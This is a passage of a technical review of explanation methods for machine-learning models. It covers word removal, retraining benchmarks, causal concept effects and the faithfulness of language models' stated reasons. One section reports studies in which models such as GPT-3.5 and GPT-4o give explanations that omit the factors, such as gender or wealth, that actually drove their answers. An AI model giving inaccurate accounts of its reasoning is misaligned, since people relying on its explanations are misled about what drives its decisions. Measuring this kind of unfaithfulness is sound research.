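The conditional version avoids impossible inputs, but it credits features that the function ignores. Kumar and colleagues do not treat this as simply an error, because someone looking for discrimination by proxy may want a feature to be credited for the information it carries. They also object that an exact calculation with d features requires 2^d distributions, which is over a million for 20 features, so in practice one has to model how the features are related. Their other objection is that the scores depend on which features one lists.

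Suppose a program approves a loan only if the applicant has a job and owns a home. Half of all applicants have a job, half own a home, and the two are independent. For an approved applicant, the job and the home each get a conditional Shapley value of 0.375. If a third field that always repeats home ownership is added, the job's value rises to 0.417 and the two home fields get 0.167 each, or 0.333 together, even though the program makes the same decision about every applicant. If the duplicated feature were sensitive, such as sex, two audits of the same program could report different amounts of influence for it.

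The marginal and conditional versions agree when the features are independent (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). Words in a sentence are not independent, so the dilemma remains for text.

### What people expect an explanation to reflect

The usual argument against unfamiliar inputs is that they make the result ambiguous. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues argued in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that when an image classifier performs worse after part of each image is removed, nobody can tell whether the missing pixels were informative or the altered images were too unlike the training images.

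Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject this argument for a single trained network. If the experimenter replaces some features and the output changes, the replacement clearly caused the change. The network might have given a different output if it had been trained on such inputs, but it would then have been a different network. Up to this point, they agree with those who would set any input to any value.

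Hase and colleagues' own complaint is that the resulting explanations are "socially misaligned", Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg's term for explanations that communicate a different kind of information from the kind people expect. They suggest that people who hear that a word was important to a prediction expect this to reflect how the network learned to treat the word as evidence. If the edited input is out-of-distribution, the importance score also reflects the network's random initial weights and design choices such as how strongly the training penalised large weights.

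They illustrate this with BERT, a language model from 2018 that learned by filling in blanks in text. Someone trains it further to classify single words as positive or negative, and then measures a word's importance by replacing it with the MASK token, which stands for a blank:

importance = f(word) − f(MASK)

The sentiment dictionary used for training contains no MASK token, so it doesn't determine f(MASK). Suppose two networks learn from this dictionary but start from different random weights, and both assign "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If the first network assigns MASK 0.50 and the second assigns it 0.90, the importance of "superb" is 0.45 in the first and 0.05 in the second, even though both have learned the same thing about the word.

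Whether this is a defect depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who needs to know how a particular network will respond to damaged text wants to include the effects of its starting weights, because they affect what users will get, while someone asking which words the network learned to rely on wants to exclude them. The difference between edited and ordinary inputs is also one of degree. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that random seeds and design choices affect predictions on ordinary inputs too, although the data constrain those predictions. Their claim about what people expect is plausible, but they experimented only on networks and did not test it.

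### Five ways of removing a word

There are several ways to remove a word from an input, and some may disturb a network more than others. Hase and colleagues compared five methods on BERT and RoBERTa, a closely related model. They trained ten copies of each on two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another (the SNLI dataset) and whether a sentence from a film review is positive (SST-2). They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured the models' accuracy.

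| Method | What the network receives | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention masking | The whole text, but with the removed words hidden from its attention mechanism | One of the two best |
| MASK token | A MASK token in place of each removed word | One of the two best |
| Deletion | A shorter text | Up to 4.72 points below attention masking |
| Zero vector | Zeros in place of the numbers that encode each removed word | Up to 10.45 points below the MASK token |
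| Marginalising | Several texts in which a language model has filled the gaps, with the results averaged | Often more than 10 points below the best |

The methods removed the same proportions of text, so Hase and colleagues attribute the differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar each method's inputs were to the models. BERT and RoBERTa were both originally trained to fill in MASK tokens, which may explain why the method that used those tokens did well.

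The poor result for marginalising is surprising, since its inputs look the most natural. Part of the reason may be that Hase and colleagues made only one random removal per text for marginalising, because it was so slow, while for the other four methods they made ten and took the majority prediction. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of familiarity. If a language model fills the gap left by "superb" with "dull", the new sentence is ordinary, but the classifier's prediction will be wrong for the original.

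### Training on edited inputs

Hase and colleagues recommend training the model on edited inputs, so that the inputs edited later resemble its training data. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. They call this Counterfactual Training, although the copies are not counterfactuals in Pearl's sense.

Accuracy on intact text fell only slightly, by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. The largest loss was about 1.5 points, on a dataset of medical evidence, and one dataset had no loss. Accuracy on texts with missing words improved by up to 22.9 points. The method of removing words also hardly mattered any more. The only clear difference was 2.23 points between attention masking and the zero vector, with 80% of the tokens removed.

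The remedy also changed the explanations' scores. Comprehensiveness, a common test, measures how far the network's confidence in its original answer falls without the words that an explanation marks as important. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, removing the words marked by the best explanations from a random search lowered the confidence of ordinary networks by 55.8 points and that of the specially trained ones by only 31.6. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs easily push an ordinary network's confidence towards 0 or 1, which inflates its scores.

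That is probably only part of the explanation. The special training rewards the network for giving the original label when most of the words are missing, so one would expect it to make the network somewhat less sensitive to removal. Hase and colleagues reply to a related worry, that removing words may change the correct label. They argue that an ideal network would learn that some evidence is hidden and lower its confidence. A real network may fall short of this ideal.

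Training also does not fully match explanation, because it removes words at random, whereas explanation methods select which words to remove. Training on selected removals could require up to a thousand times as many runs of the network, and limited attempts at it gave scores sometimes close to those of ordinary networks. Hase and colleagues therefore promise only to reduce the influence of random seeds and design choices, not to eliminate it.

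### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues went further by training new networks for each test. Their benchmark, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), evaluates methods that score the pixels of an image. The experimenter replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trains a network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A better scoring method should produce a larger drop in accuracy.

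ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, correctly labelled 76.68% of intact photographs from the ImageNet collection. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the information was evidently still there, and the original network failed because the images were unlike those it was trained on. In the ROAR test, several popular scoring methods did no better than picking pixels at random.

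One objection is that the retrained network is not the one whose predictions needed explaining. Hooker and colleagues concede this, but argue that if accuracy drops even after retraining, the original network very likely used the missing pixels too. *GANMEX* (2020) treats ROAR as a measure of how well a scoring method finds the dataset's key features, in contrast to tests of a particular network.

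Hooker and colleagues ran a small experiment to show the value of retraining, but it also shows how much the answers to the two questions can differ. They generated data with 16 features, only four of them informative about the label, and fitted a linear model. Then they removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed high until they began removing informative features, which they consider the correct result.

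However, their equations add the same random disturbance, in different amounts, to all 16 features. A linear model can use the twelve uninformative features to estimate this disturbance and subtract it from the other four, and a least-squares fit generally will. The fall in accuracy without retraining therefore largely reflected how the fitted model worked. Retraining hid this because a new model could cancel the disturbance using only the four informative features.

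A retrained network may also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found that the benchmark also favours compact, block-like removals over scattered ones, regardless of what the network does. On a collection of bird photographs, accuracy was 71% after removing a random half of the pixels but 28% after removing a single random rectangle of the same area, though neither choice used any information about the network. Blurring a method's scores makes the selected pixels clump together, and it improved the benchmark result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring cannot add information about the network, so a good ROAR result does not guarantee a good explanation.

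### Filling gaps with likely values

Another approach keeps the original network and restricts the inputs. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, compute Shapley values with the conditional version, which they call "on-manifold" because it stays in the region where real data lie. They train a second model either to generate likely values for the missing features from the known ones, or to predict the network's average output directly from the known features. Any errors in this second model carry over into the explanation.

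Their clearest test used 10,000 generated data points with 20 features each. In ordinary points, all the features are noisy copies of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% that are outliers, the first five features copy the opposite value. An outlier-detection program classified every point correctly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five highest scores to the first five features. The marginal version failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when the noise was lowest and for two-thirds when it was highest. The conditional version made far fewer errors.

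Frye and colleagues blame uncontrolled behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, but this program behaved sensibly. Combining features from different data points breaks the pattern that all ordinary points share, so it creates new outliers, and the program flagged many of them. The edits themselves introduced the property under study, which is a reason to prefer realistic edits even when a model extrapolates well.

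In a second experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns over $50,000, then trained it further so that its output no longer depended on the field for sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The altered network's marginal score for sex was zero, but the two versions had similar conditional scores. Frye and colleagues think the zero hides a dependence on sex, because the altered network can infer sex from other fields. A defender of the marginal score can answer that the zero is correct, because changing the field for sex no longer changes the output. But an auditor who cares about unequal outcomes needs to know whether the network uses information about sex from any field, and the marginal score describes only the field for sex itself.

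The conditional version can also lose sight of the network altogether. Frye and colleagues prove that if a network predicts perfectly, in the sense of giving the true probability of each outcome, its average output when only the features in T are known is

v(T) = P(y | x_T)

This depends only on the data. Frye and colleagues checked the result on a survey of drug use, predicting whether a person had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten drugs and calculated how much accuracy each drug added on average. These averages agreed with the conditional scores of a single model trained on all ten. Frye and colleagues see this agreement as a point in favour of their method, but it also means that two accurate networks with quite different internal workings would receive the same explanation.

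### Removing words and passages in large language models

These proposals date from 2018 to 2021 and concern image classifiers, tabular data and small language models. Retraining a large language model for every set of missing words would be far too expensive, and most users of commercial models cannot retrain them. Large language models also mostly learn by predicting the next token of intact text, so they have no equivalent of BERT's training on text with masked words. For this reason, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, argue that removing tokens makes the input out-of-distribution for these models, and propose replacing the tokens so that the text stays fluent.

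*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tests whether a large model can learn to cope with missing words from a few examples in its prompt. It deletes all the nouns from the inputs to OLMo 3, a recent family of open language models. With no examples, the 32-billion-parameter model retained 70% of its performance on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, but only 23% on the first part of ANLI, a harder version of the task. Five examples in the prompt raised the ANLI figure to 31%, whether or not the examples themselves contained nouns. Across the tasks and two sizes of model, the two kinds of example gave results within six points of each other, and neither was consistently better. The examples helped in a general way, but the model did not learn from them to expect missing nouns.

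Training does have that effect on smaller networks. A RoBERTa model trained on text without nouns scored 77.7 on MNLI questions without nouns, against 85.8 on intact ones. But nouns carry much of a sentence's meaning, so part of the loss in OLMo 3 must come from missing information rather than unfamiliarity.

The method of removing words still matters. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested explanations of seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with random tokens from other texts. They then calculated how often the explanation's tokens preserved the prediction better than a random set of the same size, where 50% is the rate expected by chance.

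In the most extreme case, explanations based on the attention weights of Llama 3.2 did better than random sets 86.4% of the time under deletion but only 42.6% under replacement. On long film reviews, the same model's rate was lower under deletion (71.3%) than under replacement (91.8%). On GPT-2, the MASK method gave only about 13%, compared with 60% for deletion.

Such reversals were a minority. Of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, 5 crossed the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty require for positive evidence. They describe their replacement method as keeping the input in distribution, but their own example turns "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" into "gorgeous a seductive an", which is not ordinary English. The comparison therefore shows that two strange edits can give different results, but not which result is closer to the truth. Basu and Chakraborty also prefer not to fine-tune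 the model on edited inputs. They argue that fine-tuning shows how the model would behave if it had learned to handle such inputs, whereas an auditor wants to know how the model in use behaves.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, think that the damage is often superficial. They study a systematic shift towards one answer when part of the input is missing. In one of their examples, blacking out irrelevant parts of a brain scan changed a classifier's verdict from "tumor" to "healthy", though the tumour was still visible. For text, they replaced words in medical exam questions with the string "UNKWORDS" and gave the questions to Llama 3.1 8B. Their correction leaves the network alone and adjusts only its output scores z:

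corrected scores = Wz + b

They choose W and b so that the corrected answer to a damaged input matches the network's answer to the intact one as often as possible. Across a range of medical tasks, this consistently reduced the shift, often by more than retraining did, without harming accuracy. But their measure of the shift only compares how often each answer occurs overall, so a correction can restore the right proportions of answers and still leave the effect of removing a particular word wrong.

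If explanations depended mainly on random initialisation and design, different models should disagree about which parts of a text matter. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) removed one sentence at a time from BoolQ prompts and compared the effects in eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They measured agreement between pairs of models by r², which ranges from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The median r² was 0.72 for the models' leanings towards yes or no, 0.45 for the effects of removing a sentence, and 0.17 for the effects of removing a single word. Repeated measurements agreed at 0.91 or better, so random noise cannot explain the low figure for sentences.

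These results are consistent with the complaint of Hase and colleagues, but the models also had different training data and may have learned to rely on different evidence. A cleaner test would compare models that differ only in their random seeds. However, in the third of prompts where a sentence most strongly supported its answer, Qwen 2.5 14B picked out the passage sentence with the greatest influence on GPT-4o 82% of the time, against 29% by chance. The figure was 47% for the other prompts. Removing a whole sentence therefore seems to detect evidence that both models use, at least where one sentence clearly matters.

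Removing a whole passage from a prompt often leaves an ordinary prompt, so unfamiliarity should be a smaller problem there, but the result may still not show what the experimenter wants to know. *Cited but Unused* (2026) studies systems that retrieve documents and give them to a language model along with the user's question. It tests ways to tell whether a claim in the answer came from a retrieved passage or from what the model already knew. The usual test is to remove the passage and measure how much less likely the claim becomes. Across six models, when a claim of one kind was paired with a claim of the other, this test ranked them correctly in only 54% to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A passage can make a claim more likely even if the model would have made it anyway, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about where the claim came from.

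## The view that one should intervene on the facts behind the text

Removing a word or a passage shows how a model responds to that piece of text, but people who rely on a model usually want to know how it responds to the facts the text describes. A hospital may ask whether a patient's sex changes the model's advice, and an employer may ask whether a candidate's experience counts for more than their age. A text often indicates such a fact in several places. A medical note can show that the patient is a woman through a title, a dozen pronouns and a past pregnancy, so deleting any one of them doesn't hide her sex from the model.

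Some researchers therefore include the facts in the causal model, with a graph that runs from facts to text to prediction. They set a fact to a new value, and a person or a program then writes the text that would have gone with it. This text is usually ordinary for its kind, which answers much of the complaint about unfamiliar inputs. But the researcher has to decide which facts to include, how they affect one another and how they affect the text.

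### The causal concept effect

A fact expressed by a text is known in this literature as a concept, and its causal concept effect is the change in a model's prediction when someone sets it to another value. Yash Goyal and colleagues proposed the measure for whole populations in 2019. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, define it both for a population and for a single text x:

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]
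ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), noise = ε] − f(x)

C is the concept, X is the text, and f(X) is the model's prediction, usually a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer. The first formula compares the average prediction if everyone had the value c′ with the average if everyone had c. The second is a counterfactual in Pearl's sense, because it keeps the noise terms ε that helped produce the actual text.

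In the film example, let genre be the concept, and suppose that a network receives the genre and the review and has learned the table of readers' verdicts. If every film were a horror film, the network's average output would be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66. If every film were a comedy, it would be 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.57. Changing comedy to horror thus raises the average output by 0.09. Changing only the stated genre in the network's input would raise the output by 0.4 for reviews containing "terrifying" and lower it by 0.1 for the others. The results differ because setting the genre in the causal model also changes how often reviewers choose the word.

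Suppose a horror review contains "terrifying" and the network's output for it is 0.7. The reviewer used the word because U_X was below 0.8. If U_X was 0.5, the reviewer would not have used the word about a comedy, and the output would have been 0.6. If U_X was 0.05, the reviewer would still have used it, and the output would have been 0.3. A reader can't tell from the review which case holds, so individual effects are harder to find than population effects.

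### Direct and indirect effects

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, applied a graph over facts to models that take a table of features. For a set T of known features and the remaining features R, they define the expected output as

v(T) = E[f(x_T, X_R) | do(X_T = x_T)]

Janzing and colleagues had started from the same expression, but they took the features to be numbers in a computer's fields, which do not affect one another. Heskes and colleagues take them to be facts about the world. Adding a feature j to T then changes the expected output in two ways:

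direct = E[f(x_T, x_j, X_R) | do(x_T)] − E[f(x_T, X_j, X_R) | do(x_T)]
indirect = E[f(x_T, x_j, X_R) | do(x_T, x_j)] − E[f(x_T, x_j, X_R) | do(x_T)]

(R here excludes j.) The direct part is the change in the prediction when the model is given the value of j and the other unknown features keep their distribution. The indirect part is the further change when those features respond to j. The marginal Shapley value contains only direct effects.

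Suppose a model is given the season and the temperature to predict bicycle rentals, but uses only the temperature, adding 100 rentals per degree (the figures are invented). Two days are both 2 degrees colder than the yearly average, so the model predicts 200 fewer rentals than average for each. One day is in October, which is usually 1 degree warmer than the yearly average, and the other is in December, which is usually 9 degrees colder. With an arrow from season to temperature, the scores are as follows.

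| Day | Season, marginal | Temperature, marginal | Season, causal | Temperature, causal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October | 0 | −200 | +50 | −250 |
| December | 0 | −200 | −450 | +250 |

For the December day, setting the season before the temperature lowers the expected prediction by 900, and setting it afterwards changes nothing. The average is −450, all of which is an indirect effect. The causal scores reflect that the December day was warm for the time of year.

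If a third factor had caused both season and temperature, the season's causal score would be zero, even with the same data and the same model. Heskes and colleagues illustrate this with four graphs that imply the same distribution of two features, so choosing between them requires outside knowledge.

Heskes and colleagues also trained a model made of decision trees on rental records from Washington, D.C., and compared two days in 2012 when the temperature was about 13 degrees. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October and 6,241 for 3 December. The marginal scores attributed both predictions to temperature in nearly the same way. The causal scores divided the credit between season and temperature, and the split differed between the two days. To compute the causal scores, they had to supply only a rough causal order, with season before weather, and a judgement about whether features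 at the same level affect each other or share a hidden cause.

They argue that such explanations are closer to how people think about causes, but they did not test this on users. Someone planning bicycle supplies may want to know about the season, but the explanation could mislead someone checking the program, because in the invented example the season gets a score of −450 even though the model ignores it.

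### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

It is difficult to produce the text that would have been written if a fact had been different. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to write such texts for *CEBaB*. They took 2,299 reviews from the restaurant website OpenTable and asked workers to change one aspect of the visit (food, service, ambiance or noise) to good, bad or unmentioned, and keep everything else the same. In their example, a review praises the lobster and the decor but complains of a rude waiter. Changing the lobster from excellent to terrible lowers the rating from four stars to two. The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five other workers labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the aspect had the intended value.

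Workers also gave each text a star rating, so one can compare an aspect's effect on people with its effect on a network. Changing the food from bad to good raised people's ratings by 1.84 stars on average and a BERT model's by 1.90. For service the figures were 0.98 and 1.42, and for ambiance 0.93 and 1.27. Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of effects well aligned, although service affected the network's ratings 45% more than people's.

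They built the collection mainly to evaluate explanation methods. Each method had to estimate how the network's output would change without seeing the edited review. A simple baseline did best overall. It finds another customer's review with the desired values of all four aspects and subtracts one prediction from the other. One of the more elaborate methods tied with it on the direction of the effects, but none beat it. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because several of the losing methods did not use the new value of the aspect.

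A network trained on both a review and its edited versions could have learned the effects by comparing them. Abraham and colleagues therefore trained their networks on only one text from each family of edits, 1,755 in all, and kept the other texts in those families out of the test data. The networks had thus learned from texts of the same kind as the edited ones, but had never seen two versions of the same review.

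The workers' edits leave out indirect effects. A diner who had eaten a terrible lobster might also have been harsher about the waiter, but the instructions told workers to leave the opinion of the waiter unchanged. There is also no way to check what the original diner would have written.

### Texts generated from a causal model

Toker and colleagues replaced the human editors with a structural causal model whose equations they wrote themselves. They made three datasets. In one, a model reads an interview with a nurse and predicts whether the nurse will experience verbal violence, physical violence or no violence at work. In another, it reads a post on a medical forum and chooses between migraine, sinusitis and influenza. In the third, it rates job applicants from a personal statement.

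The direction of the causal arrows differs between the datasets. A nurse's circumstances affect the risk of violence, and education and experience affect an applicant's quality. In the medical data, the disease causes the symptoms, so setting a symptom cannot change the disease, even though it may change the model's diagnosis.

Most of the equations add up the direct causes and a random number, round the result and keep it within the permitted range. A nurse's department, for example, is

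department = round(0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise)

where 0 means family practice, 1 intensive care, 2 psychiatry and 3 emergency. Gender is 1 for men and 0 for women, and race is a code from 0 to 3. The nurse graph is adapted from an epidemiological study in Minnesota, but these weights, and the treatment of race as a quantity, are conveniences.

The last equation in the model is a language model, GPT-4o, which turns the facts into a text of about 300 to 350 words. Its temperature is set to zero so that sampling adds no noise that the researchers cannot record. The same facts would then always give the same text, so Toker and colleagues add two noise terms, both pieces of text. A template determines the structure, such as the questions in the interview. A persona adds personal details, such as three "fun facts" about the nurse. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, helped write both, partly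 from real forum posts and personal statements.

Their published example concerns James, a 43-year-old African American nurse who works in a psychiatric department and has ten years' experience. They use Pearl's three steps to work out what the interview would have been like if James had been a woman.

1. Abduction is easy, because they saved the noise terms when they generated the interview. The example does not print them, but a department noise of 0.8 fits: 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.7, which rounds to 2, psychiatry.
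2. Action sets gender to 0.
3. Prediction recomputes everything that depends on gender. The department becomes 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which rounds to 1, intensive care. The licence and seniority could have changed too but did not. GPT-4o then writes a new interview from the new facts, with the same template and persona.

The risk of violence also has an equation:

risk = round(0.5 × (gender + department) − 0.2 × (age + race + licence + tenure + seniority) + 0.8 + noise)

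Before rounding, the change lowers James's risk by exactly 1, half directly and half through the department. A human editor following the instructions for the restaurant reviews would have left the nurse in psychiatry, so the edit would have captured only the direct half.

The new interview also differs in ways unrelated to the equations. James first trained as a registered nurse, while the woman started with a lower licence. In an example from the job applications, raising the applicant's social background from low to medium added a claim about leading teams that was not in the original. Under Toker and colleagues' definitions, these changes are genuine consequences of the intervention because GPT-4o is part of the causal model. A user of the results would see them differently, because if a hiring model rewards the claim about leading teams, the benchmark records that as an effect of social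 background. More generally, *Compared to What?* (2026) uses the language of causal inference to point out that the effect of a fact is not uniquely defined if different wordings of it have different effects.

Thirteen annotators checked a sample of the texts. They could find or infer 94.2% of the intended facts overall, but only 84.7% in the job applications. They also rated how plausible it was that the same person had written both versions in parallel worlds, giving an average of 4.44 out of 5. The missing facts matter more than the style, because an intervention cannot have its proper effect on a prediction if the new fact is missing from the text.

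### Which methods recover the effects

Toker and colleagues used the pairs of texts to grade explanation methods on five models. They trained three small ones (DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen 2.5) on about 1,500 generated texts per dataset, and used Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o without further training. The error in the table averages three measures of the distance between the estimated and the actual effect. Order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons in which a method correctly ranks two changes by how much each would raise the probability of an answer.

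| How the method estimates the effect | Error | Order-faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finds similar texts with the new value, using a network trained on the same prediction task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Finds texts with similar predicted probabilities for all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Finds texts with the same predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Finds similar texts, using general sentence representations | 0.49 | 0.65 |
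| Finds similar texts, using DeBERTa without further training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Has Gemini rewrite the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erases the concept from the model's internal values (medical data and trained models only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The winning method had an advantage with some of the models. It found similar texts with a DeBERTa trained on the prediction task, and its error was only 0.16 when the model being explained was also a trained DeBERTa. With GPT-4o its error was 0.48, compared with 0.52 and 0.53 for the next-best methods. With Llama it had no clear lead.

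The poor result for rewriting is more surprising, because earlier work had found it to be the best method on the restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to where the correct answers come from. People wrote the edited restaurant reviews, and a language model edits much as people do. In the new datasets, the correct text follows from equations that Gemini was not given, so it has no basis for predicting that a woman with James's noise terms would work in intensive care. Matching methods pick from texts that those equations produced.

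This explanation is convincing, but it applies to both benchmarks, since each favours methods that resemble the way it was built. The choice of prompt may also have slightly worsened Gemini's results, though by far too little to change the ranking. Toker and colleagues throughout use a prompt that distinguishes causes of the concept from its effects, which they describe as the best of four. But in their comparison on the job applications, a prompt that lists all the concepts had a lower error (0.54 against 0.57) and a higher order-faithfulness (0.58 against 0.54).

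### Sensitivity to demographic facts

The same pairs show how strongly each model responds to a fact. The score for this response is the sum of the absolute changes in all the answers' probabilities, so it ranges from 0 to 2. Some scores for the nurse interviews are below, with the effect on the actual risk in the last row.

| Model | Gender | Race | Age | Department | Licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
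| Qwen 2.5, trained on the data | 1.31 | 0.69 | 1.05 | 1.31 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1, not trained on them | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, not trained on them | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.28 |
| Effect in the causal model | 1.27 | 0.48 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 0.57 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that the two models without special training are less sensitive to demographic facts, and they believe the developers' safety training is the cause. The job applications give some support, since GPT-4o scores 0.21 for gender and 0.36 for age, while the actual effects are 0.37 and 0.91.

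The nurse data fit this explanation less well. Llama hardly responds to anything in them, including the department, so its low scores for gender and race don't need a separate explanation. GPT-4o responds less to a nurse's licence than to gender. Its score for race is higher than both the effect in the causal model and the score of any other language model tested.

Even that high score for race, 0.72, could be partly or entirely an indirect effect, because in the causal model race affects the department, and GPT-4o reacts strongly to the department. Separating the direct effect of race from the indirect effect would require changing race while keeping the department and the other facts fixed.

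The comparison with the last row is also fair only for the trained models, which could learn from 1,500 examples that men in these data face more violence. Llama and GPT-4o had no information about the weights the researchers chose, so their distance from the last row is not an error.

Training also affects how familiar the texts are to a model. The noise in the equations is normally distributed, so every combination of facts has some probability and positivity holds by construction. There are 3,456 combinations of the seven facts about a nurse, more than twice the number of training texts, so a trained model has not seen most of them. But it has seen many texts in the same style, with the same kinds of facts combined differently. An untrained model may not have. Llama, for example, may have seen few interviews in which a nurse states age, race and gender in turn to a human resources officer.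 GPT-4o wrote the texts, so at least their style should be familiar to it. Toker and colleagues defend synthetic text because language models write a growing share of the text that other models process. That is a fair point about style, but it does not make such interviews common.

### Checking a model's stated reasons

Language models often explain their answers, and concept effects can be used to check those explanations. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the candidates' genders were swapped and everything else stayed the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

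The general method of Matton and colleagues compares two numbers for every concept in a question. The first is the concept's causal effect, which is how far the distribution of the model's answers moves when another language model rewrites the question with that concept changed or removed. They measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The second is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as a reason. They define faithfulness as the correlation between the two numbers across concepts. A score of 1 means the explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effects.

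They tested three models on questions designed to provoke social bias and on questions from medical licensing exams. The brackets give 90% credible intervals.

| Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social bias | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) |
| Medical | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

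The oldest model has the highest score on both tasks, but each score is based on only 30 questions and the intervals overlap widely. The individual cases are more informative. In one, two men are helping with a bake sale. The rich man checks the oven, the low-income man asks for help with measurements, and the question is which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always replied that this could not be determined. Its explanations always cited the men's tasks and never their wealth, yet wealth had an effect of 0.64 and the tasks only 0.03. When the information about wealth was removed, GPT-4o often picked the man who asked for help. Matton and colleagues infer that safety training made the model decline to answer when a question mentioned a social group, and that the explanations did not reveal this. The experiment shows that wealth influenced the answers. Safety training is a likely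 cause, but they did not test it.

In a medical case, a 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat and refuses food. When explaining its recommended treatment, Claude never mentioned her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect on its answer (0.32), but nearly always mentioned her refusal of treatment, which had an effect of 0.10. The omission is good evidence that the explanations were incomplete, but the small effect of refusal is weaker evidence that Claude cited a false reason. Several details in the question point to an eating disorder, so removing one may hardly change the answer even if Claude relied on all of them.

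*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) has since applied this kind of test to clinical questions, where a model may answer correctly but cite facts that its answer did not depend on. It describes its score as a measure of sensitivity to edits, which does not reveal the model's internal mechanism.

In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) used the idea to try to make models' explanations more faithful. They remove from the question every concept that the model's explanation did not mention, then ask again. On factual questions with a hint about the answer, this raised the faithfulness score of Qwen3.5-9B from 0.27 to 0.87 and that of Gemma 4 12B from 0.34 to 0.92. A large improvement was expected because the method deletes the hint whenever the explanation leaves it out. On the social-bias questions, three models scored between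 0.62 and 0.78 without the method, and the gains from using it were within the margin of error.

They also used a rival test from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. The test measures gain, the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes. On the same social-bias questions, Qwen3.5-9B had a faithfulness score of 0.78 but a gain of only 0.006. The two results are compatible because the correlation concerns the size of each concept's effect, not its direction. An explanation can therefore mention the right facts but barely help an observer predict what the model would answer if those facts changed.

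### The choice of graph

Matton and colleagues assume that each concept can change without affecting the others, so their graph has no arrows between concepts. This assumption suits a question about two invented job candidates better than one about a patient whose low blood pressure may have caused their collapse. They acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. Luo and colleagues make the same assumption and suggest a causal graph as a future improvement. They also found that their editing model often confused the two people in a question, so they had to relabel them Person 1 and Person 2.

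If the graph has arrows, someone has to choose them. Toker and colleagues reply that their graphs need not match the real world, because they want to know how facts affect the model's predictions, not nurses or patients. This is a good defence of the benchmark, because all the explanation methods are tested on the same graph and the ranking shows which of them recover its effects. It is less help to someone who wants to audit a model, because the effect on the prediction also depends on the graph. If gender did not affect department, the female version of James would still work in psychiatry, and the same model would be given a different interview.

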